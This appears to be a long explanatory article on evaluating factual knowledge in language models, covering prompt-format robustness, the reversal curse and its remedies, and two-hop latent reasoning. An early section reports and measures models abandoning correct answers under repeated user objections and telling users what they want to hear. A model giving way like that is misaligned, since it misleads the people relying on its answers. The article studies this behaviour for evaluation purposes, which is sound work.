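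Changing the task can also change which question a model answers. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers. A model given "Anne Redpath died in" may continue with "1965", which is true, so a tester who wants a place should write "Anne Redpath died in the city of". *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) compares matched versions of the same question in four formats, and a tester checking one fact should do the same.

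### A user who insists

In Dutta, Patil and Bajaj's experiment, Qwen 3.5 gave up 55 percent of its right answers to a simulated user who insisted on a false one for up to four turns. That rate depends on how long the user persists. If Qwen had the same chance $q$ of giving way at each turn, then

$$1-(1-q)^4=0.55,$$

and $q$ is about 0.18. On that assumption, a user who objected only once would have changed 18 percent of the answers. The real chance may well differ from turn to turn, so a study should report the result after each one.

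Some movement is reasonable, because an objection is evidence. Suppose a model has good reason to be 90 percent sure of its answer, and users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. After an objection, the odds that the answer is right fall from 9 to 1 to

$$9\times\frac{0.1}{0.6}=1.5\text{ to }1,$$

or 60 percent. The model should sound less certain, but it should still say Edinburgh. If the same user repeats the same objection three more times without giving a reason, that adds almost nothing. A scanned death certificate would be a good reason to change the answer.

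To find out whether a model is weighing evidence or simply agreeing, a tester can also correct it when it is wrong. If the model drops 55 percent of its right answers under false objections and 55 percent of its wrong answers under true ones, it gives way at the same rate whether or not the objection is true. If it drops 10 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, it is clearly drawing on something it learned.

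When a model concedes that Redpath died in London, it may have accepted the user's claim, or it may only be telling the user what they want to hear. Its weights have not changed in either case, so in a new conversation it should name Edinburgh about as often as before. The tester can separate the two explanations only within the same conversation, by asking something on which the user has expressed no view, such as whether Redpath died in Scotland. If the model answers yes, its concession was probably only verbal. If it answers no, it is reasoning from the claim, as it would if it had accepted it. The tester can then ask what a reference book would give as her place of death. If the model answers Edinburgh, it can still produce the fact and tell it apart from what the user said.

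These questions cannot rule out that the model is only being polite, because it may keep agreeing with the user in every answer without having changed its view. A tester with access to the model's internal states could examine those too. *Fair Fact-Checking* trains a probe to tell whether a model has the relevant information before it answers, and the tester could try the same method after each objection. But probes can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, as Herrmann and Levinstein found with negated sentences, so the tester would first have to check the probe on conversations in which nobody objects.

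Sticking to a correct answer when a user keeps disagreeing is also less central to knowing a fact than answering a plain rewording of the question, because people who know a fact sometimes abandon it when contradicted. Results on this should therefore be reported separately, and a developer building a tutoring system may care about them more than any others.

### A grid for one fact

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes running the same prompt again from changing things like the order of the answers or the conversation history. The grid below includes both. The tester runs each row ten times, each time in a new conversation, with the model's usual sampling settings.

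| Row | What to send | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | In which city did the painter Anne Redpath die? | Edinburgh |
| Layout | The same question in capitals, after the label "Question:" | Edinburgh |
| Answer form | The same question, with the answer in JSON | Edinburgh, even if the JSON is faulty |
| French | The question in French | Edinburgh or Édimbourg |
| Russian | The question in Russian, with her name in Russian letters | Edinburgh, in either script |
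| Sentence | Complete: "Anne Redpath died in the city of" | Edinburgh |
| Claims | True or false: she died in Edinburgh. In a new conversation: she died in London. | True, then false |
| Pressure | After a right answer, up to four objections that it was London | Edinburgh each time, with or without a request for evidence |
| Correction | Ask about a painter whose place of death the model gets wrong, then supply the right city | The model accepts it |
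| Role | Speak as a character who believes that she died in London, and say where she died | London |
| Detail | In which country did she die? | Scotland or the United Kingdom |

A weak baseline makes the other rows hard to interpret. If the model names Edinburgh in only five of ten tries, five out of ten in French doesn't indicate a problem with French. Even with a strong baseline, a row can score low by chance. A model with a 0.9 chance of passing each try will pass seven or fewer out of ten about 7 percent of the time. Over the six rows from layout to claims, the chance of at least one such result is $1-0.93^6$, or about 35 percent. The tester should therefore repeat a low row before trying to explain it.

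If the row stays low, the tester should read the replies. In the answer-form row, a reply that names Edinburgh in broken JSON shows that the model has trouble following the format. If the model names another city, the tester should try several other painters in the same row. Failures on most of them suggest that the format is the cause, while a failure only on Redpath suggests that the model's knowledge of this fact is weak. The tester can make the same comparison for the two languages, after the check with her name in Latin letters.

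In the claims row, a model that answers "true" to both statements, or "false" to both, may simply favour that word. *Fair Fact-Checking* corrects for this by scoring how strongly a model prefers "true" to "false" for each claim and setting the cutoff at the median score for a separate set of claims. A tester who can see only the replies can reword the task so that the answers are "correct" and "incorrect".

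A tester can conclude little from a failure in the pressure row without the result of the correction row. If the model gives way in both, the tester should then ask whether Redpath died in Scotland. Failing the role or detail row is not evidence against the model knowing where Redpath died, but a model that keeps saying "Edinburgh" when asked for something else may have passed some earlier rows for the wrong reason.

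## Asking the question in reverse

Every question in the grid for Anne Redpath gives her name and asks about her death. The reverse would be "Who died in Edinburgh?", which has thousands of right answers, so a model can answer correctly without naming her. A reverse question can test knowledge of a fact only if the object fits one subject, or a few that the tester can list.

The reversed question also has to use the inverse relation. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, write a fact as $A\,R\,B$ and its reverse as $B\,R^{-1}A$, where $R^{-1}$ is the inverse of the relation $R$. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of". Swapping only the names in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" gives the false claim that he is her mother. Even sentences with "is" can't always be reversed.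 "Paris is a city" gives no reason to answer "Paris" when asked to name a city in Peru. As Jeon and colleagues point out, a test built on an invalid swap may only measure whether a model reverses statements too readily.

### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues use the term "reversal curse" for the failure of a model trained on "A is B" to produce A when given B. To test for it, they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, then paired them at random, as with Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Thirty of the people appeared in the training text only with the name first, and thirty only with the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used, for a total of 3,600 sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and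 then asked about each fact in ten new wordings, using greedy decoding.

| Order in the training text | Right when asked in the same order (%) | Right when asked in reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. Picking one of the 30 names at random would have scored about 3 percent.

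A model could score zero and still have learned something, if training had made the right name more probable but not probable enough for the model to produce it. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and in 11 of them the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one. The 12 results are not independent, because the runs used the same facts, but they make it hard to argue that the models had partly learned the reverse.

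Changing the training settings did not help, and neither did switching to a Llama model or enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents. The problem also isn't limited to statements about who someone is. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. The models later gave the right answer more than 80 percent of the time when the instruction had put the question first ("Answer [question] with [answer]"), but less than 7 percent of the time when it had put the answer first ("Answer with [answer] when you see [question]").

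Like GPT-4, the models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. Given the statement and three worked examples, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, answered at least 96.7 percent of the reverse questions correctly.

### Celebrities and their parents

To see whether the same holds for real facts, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular people on the film website IMDb. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33 percent of those pairs.

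The 33 percent is a share of only those pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. On those pairs its score in the other direction was 100 percent by construction, so the gap is wider than 79 against 33 suggests. But this selection also hid the opposite failure, because it excluded any pair for which GPT-4 could name the celebrity from the parent but not the parent from the celebrity. A fairer test would take the pairs from another source and ask both questions about all of them.

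A parent may also have several children. Tom Cruise has three sisters, so a model that names one of them when asked for a child of his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, is right, but it has not produced the fact being tested. Berglund and colleagues allowed for this by sampling ten answers to each question and, generously, counting a success if the celebrity came up at least once. Elsewhere they give GPT-4's score as 28 percent, perhaps because they averaged the ten tries there.

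"The Reversal Curse" presents its GPT-4 result as tentative, mainly because the researchers could not tell whether the model had seen these facts in only one order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could make it decline questions about parents. The researchers therefore tested Llama models without such training, and these were also much better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity from the parent. A slightly different prompt might still have raised the scores.

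Fame is another difficulty. Plenty of articles about Tom Cruise mention his mother, but few are about her. The child is always the famous one in these pairs, so a model that does better when the question contains a famous name would produce the same gap. With Barack Obama and his daughters, the question that names the parent would presumably be easier. Testers could separate fame from direction by using pairs of about equally famous people, such as politicians married to each other.

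A larger training text would not remove the problem, because some facts will always be rare. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that many facts occur only once even in a huge collection, and therefore in only one order. They also give the example of the American national anthem, which almost everyone has read in one order only. In March 2024, GPT-4 could name the line after a given one, but when they asked for the line before, it gave one from the wrong place.

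### Why one order does not teach the other

Take the sentence "Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*", and call the name $A$, the verb $R$ and the film $B$. A model that reads from left to right gives the sentence the probability

$$p(A)\;p(R\mid A)\;p(B\mid A,R),$$

and training on the sentence raises these factors. To say who directed the film, the model needs a high probability for $A$ given $B$ and the inverse relation. That is not one of the factors, because at no point in the sentence does the model have to predict the director from the film.

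This explains why training gives no direct signal for the reverse question, but not why so little carries over. A model uses the same weights for all its predictions, and the fine-tuned GPT-3 did answer questions in new wordings when the order stayed the same. Jeon and colleagues, building on earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, worked through a model with a single layer, in which each word in the context adds to the scores of the candidates for the next word. Let $Y_{C,A}$ be the support that $A$ in the context gives to $C$ as the next word. If the model has to predict $B$ after $A$, the loss is $L=-\log p(B)$, and

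$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}}=-\beta\,\big(1-p(B)\big),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,B}}=0\ \text{ for every word } C,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the model's attention that falls on $A$. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It increases $Y_{B,A}$, the support that the director gives to the film. It leaves $Y_{A,B}$, the support that the film gives to the director, exactly as it was, because the film was not yet in the context when the model made its prediction. In a version with only two words and weights that start at zero, the probability of $B$ after $A$ approaches 1, while the probability of $A$ after $B$ stays at one divided by the size of the vocabulary. With 50,000 words, that is 0.002 percent however long the training goes on.

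Nobody has proved the same result for large models, which have many layers. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in them, where training on "A is B" may change how the model represents $A$ to include information about $B$, but nothing in the process rewards the matching change to how it represents $B$.

If this account is right, the same model should be able to reverse facts once its training makes it predict the name from the description. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this on GLM, a family of models that can learn either by predicting the next word or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides. They fine-tuned two sizes on the invented celebrities, always with the name first. After next-word training, both scored 0 percent in reverse. After fill-in-the-blank training, the model with 2 billion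 weights scored 88 percent and the one with 10 billion scored 74 percent. In the trained direction, both methods scored between 63 and 72 percent. Since the starting models and the facts were the same, the difference in reverse has to come from the training method.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to train the model on both orders. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words reversed but names left intact. The models still read from left to right, but in the second copy Mary Lee Pfeiffer came before Cruise. In a small artificial task with coded names, this raised accuracy on unseen reverse questions from 0 to 100 percent. Keeping names intact mattered, because reversing every word worked for 96 percent of two-word names but only 2 percent of five-word names.

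Golovneva and colleagues then used 100,000 invented biographies and asked for a person's full name from their details. Given all six details, accuracy rose from 0 to 99 percent, but given only the date of birth, it stayed at 0. They think the date alone fails because a reversed biography puts the name after all the details, so the model links the name to the details as a group rather than to any one of them. There may also be a simpler reason. If the dates span a single century, there are only about 36,500 of them for 100,000 people, so many of the questions have no unique answer.

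Results on real people were much weaker. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and gave them ten tries to name a celebrity, given the name of a parent. Models trained the ordinary way with the same amount of computation succeeded 3.9 percent of the time, and those trained with the best form of reverse training succeeded 10.4 percent of the time. Models this small know few such facts in either direction, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain.

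Another approach uses masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They train on text with random words blanked out, so they sometimes have to recover the name from what comes after it. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and three left-to-right models on facts stated in one direction only. The table gives their scores on the reverse questions. The first two columns cover celebrities and their parents, and T-REx is a collection of facts about many topics.

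| Model | Trained from parent to child (%) | Trained from child to parent (%) | T-REx (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 48.3 | 43.7 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B (diffusion) | 50.0 | 54.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Some of the right answers about real people may come from pre-training, which could account for Llama's 15.9 percent, but the diffusion models did far better on every set. Filling in blanks only partly explains this. When a model learns to fill the gap in "[blank] directed *A Journey Through Time*", the film is to the right of the gap, whereas in the reverse question it is to the left. Jeon and colleagues argue that the learning carries over because, in most modern designs, a word's position affects how much attention it gets but not what it contributes. In their one-layer experiments with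 sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5 percent for a design that mixes position into the contribution, and 43.1 and 99.8 percent for two that do not.

A newer method keeps ordinary next-word training. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add training sentences that seem to carry no information, of the form "The name of Bob is Bob". They proved that this lets a one-layer model answer the reversed question, assuming the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. They also trained the 1-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on questions and answers about 100 invented couples. The questions asked for the name of Alice's husband (Bob), the wife of Alice's husband (Alice) and the name of Bob (Bob). When then asked who Bob's wife was, the model was right about half the time, compared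 with 0 percent when it was trained only on who Alice's husband was.

The recipe's success depends heavily on its details. With the plain version, "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts, and about 60 percent of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was near 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers, but 10 percent when they were three tokens long. It also ranged from 12 to 55 percent depending on one training setting. Ma and colleagues chose the value of that setting that did best on the reverse questions themselves, so accuracy might be lower on a new test.

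### One fact or two entries

A model that answers in both directions after one of these remedies may have stored one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They trained models on most facts in both directions and on the rest in one direction only, then asked about the rest in reverse. One training method was the fill-in-the-blank training that BERT uses. The other used a left-to-right model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, and placed a copy of each sentence with a blank in it before the full sentence. When the blank hid the name, the model had already seen the rest of the fact by the time it had to write the name. For the artificial set, they trained small models from scratch instead.

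They then repeated the training but never blanked out the name that the reverse question would ask for.

| Facts | Fill-in-the-blank (%) | Left-to-right with blanked copy (%) | Either method, name never blanked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

So the models could answer the reverse question only if training had made them predict the name. Training on thousands of other facts in both directions did not teach them a rule they could apply to a new one. The training text included all but 200 of the 40,000 sequences in the artificial set, yet accuracy without the blanked names was still zero.

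The identity bridge's training text includes a question whose answer is Alice, but none that gives Bob and has Alice as the answer, so a model evidently doesn't always need to practise the exact prediction. Practice in producing the names is not enough by itself, however. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write out names at random from a list of invented people, and it still failed to reverse the facts about them when it answered without thinking first.

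Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared a model's internal state when it was about to complete a fact with its state when it was about to complete the reverse. The two were far apart, in some cases roughly as far apart as the states for unrelated facts. They then trained a probe to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. For the left-to-right model, the probe could not distinguish that step from a step to an unrelated fact. For the fill-in-the-blank model, it mainly confused that step with a step to another fact about the same subject. They conclude that the models had stored each direction as a separate entry.

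This evidence is weaker than the experiment with the blanks, because a model about to output "Barrington" and one about to output *A Journey Through Time* should be in different states even if both draw on a single stored fact. The comparisons also covered only 20 facts, the probe could find only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which method groups facts more strongly by subject. But the one-layer analysis of diffusion models leads to the same conclusion by a different method. In that analysis, filling in the director raises $Y_{A,B}$, while filling in the film raises a separate number, $Y_{B,A}$.

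Someone editing a model should care how many entries it has for a fact, though a user who only wants the answer need not. Berglund and colleagues report that Meng and colleagues, who developed a method for editing single facts inside a model, found that their edits did not carry over to the reverse question. If a footballer moves to a new club, an editor could correct the answer to "Which club does he play for?" while the model still lists him among his old club's players.

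### Answering in reverse by checking forwards

Models answer reverse questions much better when they can choose from a list of names. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the invented celebrities. For people whose names came before their descriptions in training, the models scored between 0.3 and 3.9 out of 100 when they had to produce the name from the description. When they could pick the name from four options, they were right 65 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

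When a person's description came before their name in training, the models could usually name the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* if asked directly, but did no better than chance when choosing from four names. Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, and found that they nearly always began with a name, even if the question gave a description. This works when the name came first in training, because the model can recall what each person in the options did and pick the one who fits. When the name came last, the names in the options don't help the model recall the descriptions. One model wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton, one of the options, had composed the work, and chose him.

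Lin and colleagues take the models' success with options as a sign that they understand that A and B are the same person. It may only show that the models can recall the original fact four times and compare. Either way, the models have more than an association between the words, because names and descriptions also appeared together in the cases where they failed.

Thinking lets a model come up with its own candidate answers. Chaudhry and colleagues taught Gemini 2.5 Flash a set of invented facts, then trained it to think before answering by rewarding right answers. This worked well when the model could reach the answer by combining several facts. They call a reversal strict when the model can't do this and has to reverse the fact itself. Without thinking, the model failed on strict reversals even with 16 tries at each question. Thinking brought it clearly above chance, but it still did much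 worse than when it had the facts in its prompt.

In one successful case, the model had to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. It came up with an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and at least 15 other people, recalled what each was known for, and rejected them. So it was still using each fact in the order it had learned, from name to description. This works only if the model comes up with the right name and then checks it correctly, and Chaudhry and colleagues found the checking unreliable. Their set had 120 names, and they trained the model to write out names at random so that each would have some chance of coming up. A model asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has no such list, though the surname or a mention of Hollywood might shorten the search.

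These experiments don't show how the largest models of late 2026 would do. Qwen 3.5 4B, the newest model in the table above, is small. Jeon and colleagues included it to see whether a reasoning model would escape the problem, but they limited its answers to 32 tokens, which left almost no room to reason. Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reverse questions, with and without thinking, and regard most failures as failures of recall. But they used real facts from Wikipedia, and nobody outside the companies knows the order in which the training text states those facts.

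### How people do

The studies of human backward recall that Berglund and colleagues cite mostly concern sequences, such as strings of digits that people repeat forwards or backwards. One of them, by Li and Lewandowsky, found that changing the visual layout affected backward recall but not forward recall, and some psychologists have concluded that the two directions use different mechanisms. Other work found that primates often fail to reverse an order they have learned. Similarly, many people who know the national anthem would have to sing from an earlier point to find the line before a given one.

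A fact such as who directed a film is more like a pair than a sequence. Psychologists study pairs with paired-associate tests, in which people learn pairs of words and then try to recall one word when shown the other. Michael Kahana and others have found that people do about equally well whichever word they are shown. If facts work the same way, someone who had read thirty times that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* should quite often be able to say who directed it, and a score of zero would be far outside the human range. But a list of word pairs differs from a biography, and people studying pairs expect a test, so they can rehearse them in both directions. A direct comparison would have people read the same invented biographies without telling them what the questions will be.

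A score near zero for a whole set of invented facts is therefore strong evidence that the models lack something that people have. A single failure on a real fact is much weaker evidence. The question may have a second valid answer, the difference in fame may affect the result, and the tester usually doesn't know whether the model ever read the fact in the order being tested. For models with public training text, Berglund and colleagues suggest searching that text for facts that occur in one order only. A tester could ask about such a fact both ways, then repeat the reverse question with four names to choose from. If the model can answer the direct question and pick the right name but can't produce it without the list, it has learned the fact in the one order it was given.

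## Asking for what follows from the fact

A model that can state a fact in only one direction may still be able to draw conclusions from it. If it knows that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his wife, it should be able to say who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" was. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use this example in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. It is a two-hop question, meaning that the answer requires joining two facts. The question never mentions Lennon, who links the song to the wife, and researchers call such a link the bridge. (A careful marker would also accept Cynthia Powell, Lennon's first wife.)

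A model that gets the question wrong may not know who performed the song or whom Lennon married, or it may know both facts and fail to combine them. Only the last failure is evidence of whether the model can use what it knows, so a tester also has to ask about each fact separately.

### How many right answers to expect

Suppose a model correctly names the performer for 90 percent of songs and the spouse for 90 percent of performers. If the two kinds of error are independent, it has both facts for

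$$0.9\times 0.9=0.81$$

of the songs. A model that joined facts perfectly and never guessed would therefore score about 81 percent on the two-hop questions. Only a shortfall below 81 counts against its ability to join them, so a score of 78 percent is nearly perfect and a score of 50 percent is 31 points short.

Errors are rarely independent, because a model that knows an obscure song is also more likely to know about its singer's marriage. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two single scores, the share of songs for which the model has both facts must satisfy

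$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\;P(\text{both})\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2).$$

If two scores are both 90 percent, the share of items correct on both lies between 80 and 90 percent, so multiplying the scores to get 81 percent gives a good enough estimate. If both scores are 60 percent, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and the product, 36 percent, could be far off.

It is safer to count pair by pair. In 2022, Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and they named the shortfall the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both single questions right:

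$$\text{gap}=1-\frac{N(\text{both single answers and the two-hop answer right})}{N(\text{both single answers right})}.$$

Chance can still inflate the gap. If a model samples its answers and has a 90 percent chance of recalling each fact on any try, it will recall both facts together only 81 percent of the time. A tester who asked each single question once and kept the pairs the model got right would find a gap of 19 percentage points, even if the model joins facts perfectly. The tester can remove most of this error by asking each single question several times and keeping only the pairs that the model nearly always gets right.

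Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often newer models fail a two-step task when they can do each step separately. They wrote 18 tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author. Each prompt showed ten solved examples and then a new item, and the models answered with greedy decoding. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 percent of the items for which it could do both steps.

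They then compared models of different sizes on four of the tasks. The gap fell from 72 percent for the smallest Llama 3, with 1 billion weights, to 39 percent for the largest, with 405 billion. For OLMo 2, it fell from 74 percent at 1 billion weights to 49 percent at 32 billion. Each increase in size helped less than the one before, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion.

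These averages are only partly about facts. One of the four tasks was arithmetic, and another was to translate a word's opposite into Spanish. The opposite of "bogus" could be "authentic", "genuine" or "real", each with its own translation, but the marking required an exact match. A model could therefore give a sensible answer at every step and still add to the gap. The factual tasks also had ambiguous items. In a task about film directors, the expected answer for *Cape Fear* was 1942, the year Martin Scorsese was born. But his film is a remake of a 1962 film directed by J. Lee Thompson, and a model that gave Thompson's birth year, 1914, would be marked wrong.

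### Right answers that skip the middle step

A model can also answer a two-hop question correctly without using the bridge. Articles about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model might give her name without using the link to Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut. A score that includes shortcuts overstates how well a model uses the two facts.

A model could answer some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's examples without working out the intermediate fact. They ask for the capital of the country that contains Mount Rainier National Park, which is Washington, D.C. The park is in Washington State, so a model could begin the right answer without identifying the country. For Taq-i Kisra, a ruined palace in Iraq, the capital is Baghdad, which is also the nearest big city. They also ask where the manufacturer of the Toyota Alphard has its headquarters, and the answer is a city called Toyota.

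A tester can choose items on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The capital of the country where the Sydney Opera House stands is Canberra, and a model that relies on association will probably say Sydney. If such items are hard to find, the tester can estimate how often guessing succeeds, for example by giving the model only the part of the question that it might be guessing from. Suppose a share $c$ of the answers comes from joining the facts, and the model guesses the rest correctly at a rate $g$. Its accuracy is then

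$$a=c+(1-c)\,g,\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

A model with 40 percent accuracy and a guessing rate of 25 percent would join the facts only 20 percent of the time. This estimate assumes the model would guess equally well on questions where it can join the facts and on those where it can't.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look directly for the bridge, or intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick took the state of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 after each layer and converted it into the words it was closest to, a method called the logit lens. When the model correctly translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, the opposite itself usually showed up in the middle layers. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. Across the tasks, how clearly the intermediate answer appeared was only weakly related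 to how often the model was right.

The model may have represented the director in a form that the logit lens can't read, although a second decoding method and some experiments that altered the internal states gave similar results. If the model goes straight from the film to the year, its right answer is no evidence that it used its knowledge of who directed the film. Balesni and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and found both routes, with some circuits working through the bridge and others taking a shortcut.

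In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether naming that song, instead of something unconnected with Stevie Wonder, made the model recall him internally, and then whether stronger recall of him made the model draw more on what it knew about his mother. They found both steps in more than 80 percent of prompts for some types of relation, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using his identity to recall his mother.

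### Facts that no text has joined

To exclude shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 chains of facts in which one person is married to another, who was born in some city. Russ, for example, is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on questions about the marriages and birthplaces, with 30 wordings of each. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could learn to answer that sort of question. The researchers then asked the models the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

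All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they answered most of the new two-hop questions when they could think first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could examine gave the right city no higher probability than a randomly chosen one. Balesni and colleagues call this failure the two-hop curse.

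A model processes its input in layers, one after another, so it has to identify Hay before it reaches the layers that store her birthplace. If the facts had been stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and the models should have answered about half the questions. Balesni and colleagues tried to force the right order by training the marriages into the first 12 or so layers of Llama 3 and the birthplaces into the next 12, but the two-hop score stayed at chance.

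The models did better when one of the two facts came from pre-training. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts about fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked for the release year of her favourite language. Llama recalled more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, so a model that always combined the facts it recalled would have scored about 64 percent. Without writing out its reasoning first, Llama scored roughly 20 percent, which is less than a third of that but well above chance.

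Balesni and colleagues are nearly right to say that shortcuts can't explain this, since the people do not exist. In one of their examples, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, where Virtanen is a very common surname, so a model might guess some answers from her name. But her name gives no clue to a programming language. The result is good evidence that a model can combine facts that no text has combined, though it usually doesn't.

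### Why one fact can be harder to use than another

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), suggests why it mattered where the second fact came from. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The entities and relations were arbitrary symbols, but each question was like asking for the birthplace of someone's mother. The training text stated every fact on its own and also included 273,600 two-hop statements, which drew on 95 percent of the facts. The other 5 percent never appeared in a two-hop statement, so the models had no practice combining them with other facts.

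The table shows how the models did on two-hop questions that were not in the training text. The looped model runs its input through the same layers twice.

| Fact about the mother | Fact about the birthplace | Ordinary model | Looped model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100 |
| Not practised | Practised | Improved late in training | 97 |
| Practised | Not practised | Near chance | 97 |
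| Not practised | Not practised | Near chance | 84 |

The ordinary model had learned every fact, but it could not use a birthplace that it had never practised using. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the layers learn. When the training text states a birthplace on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the mother, and the upper layers have to look up her birthplace, which they have never done for this fact. Running the same layers twice solves the problem because the layers that learned the birthplace run again once the mother has been found.

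This may explain the result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. Their models were trained on Hay's birthplace only in isolation, whereas pre-training text probably mentions the release date of Scala in connection with many other things. If so, inference should fail more often for obscure facts than for well-known ones, even when a model answers single questions about both equally reliably.

The experiments used eight-layer models and a made-up language, so the size of the effect in large models is unknown. On sentences built from Wikidata, the looped version of the same model scored 79 percent when only the second fact was unpractised and 66 percent when neither was practised. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that three existing designs, two of them looped, answered at most 1.2 percent of two-hop questions whose bridge had never served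 as a bridge in training. This result is harder to interpret because those designs had hardly learned to join facts at all, scoring below 32 percent even when the bridge had served as one.

Zhang and Chen then built models that feed the bridge into a second pass as if it were a word in the text. When trained in the usual way to predict every next word, the best version reached an average of 78 percent on questions with unpractised bridges. Its accuracy fell with further training, ending between 14 and 86 percent depending on the run. It could still recall both single facts throughout, so testing only the single questions would not have revealed the decline.

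### With and without thinking

When a model writes "The performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon" before it answers, Lennon's name enters the context window, and the model then only has to answer an ordinary question about Lennon's wife. Thinking splits one two-hop question into two one-hop questions, which is why Balesni and colleagues' models could answer only when they thought first.

Thinking does not always close the gap. On Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, the gap was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from about the same time that thinks before answering. For DeepSeek's models, it fell only from 41 to 31 percent. Thinking may not account for all of the improvement from GPT-4o to o4-mini, because OpenAI doesn't publish how it trains its models and both models could use outside tools.

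The strongest models of 2026 can follow longer chains without thinking than these results would suggest. In a test that required models to follow several links in a row, *Think Fast* (2026) reports a normalised accuracy above 50 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, with both five and six links. If that were a plain success rate and each link succeeded independently, the model would be following each one at least

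$$0.5^{1/6}\approx 0.89$$

of the time. Results from models with 8 billion weights are therefore a poor guide to what the largest ones can do. A chain test alone does not show how well Opus 4.7 would join two obscure facts from its training, however, since following links and recalling facts are separate demands.

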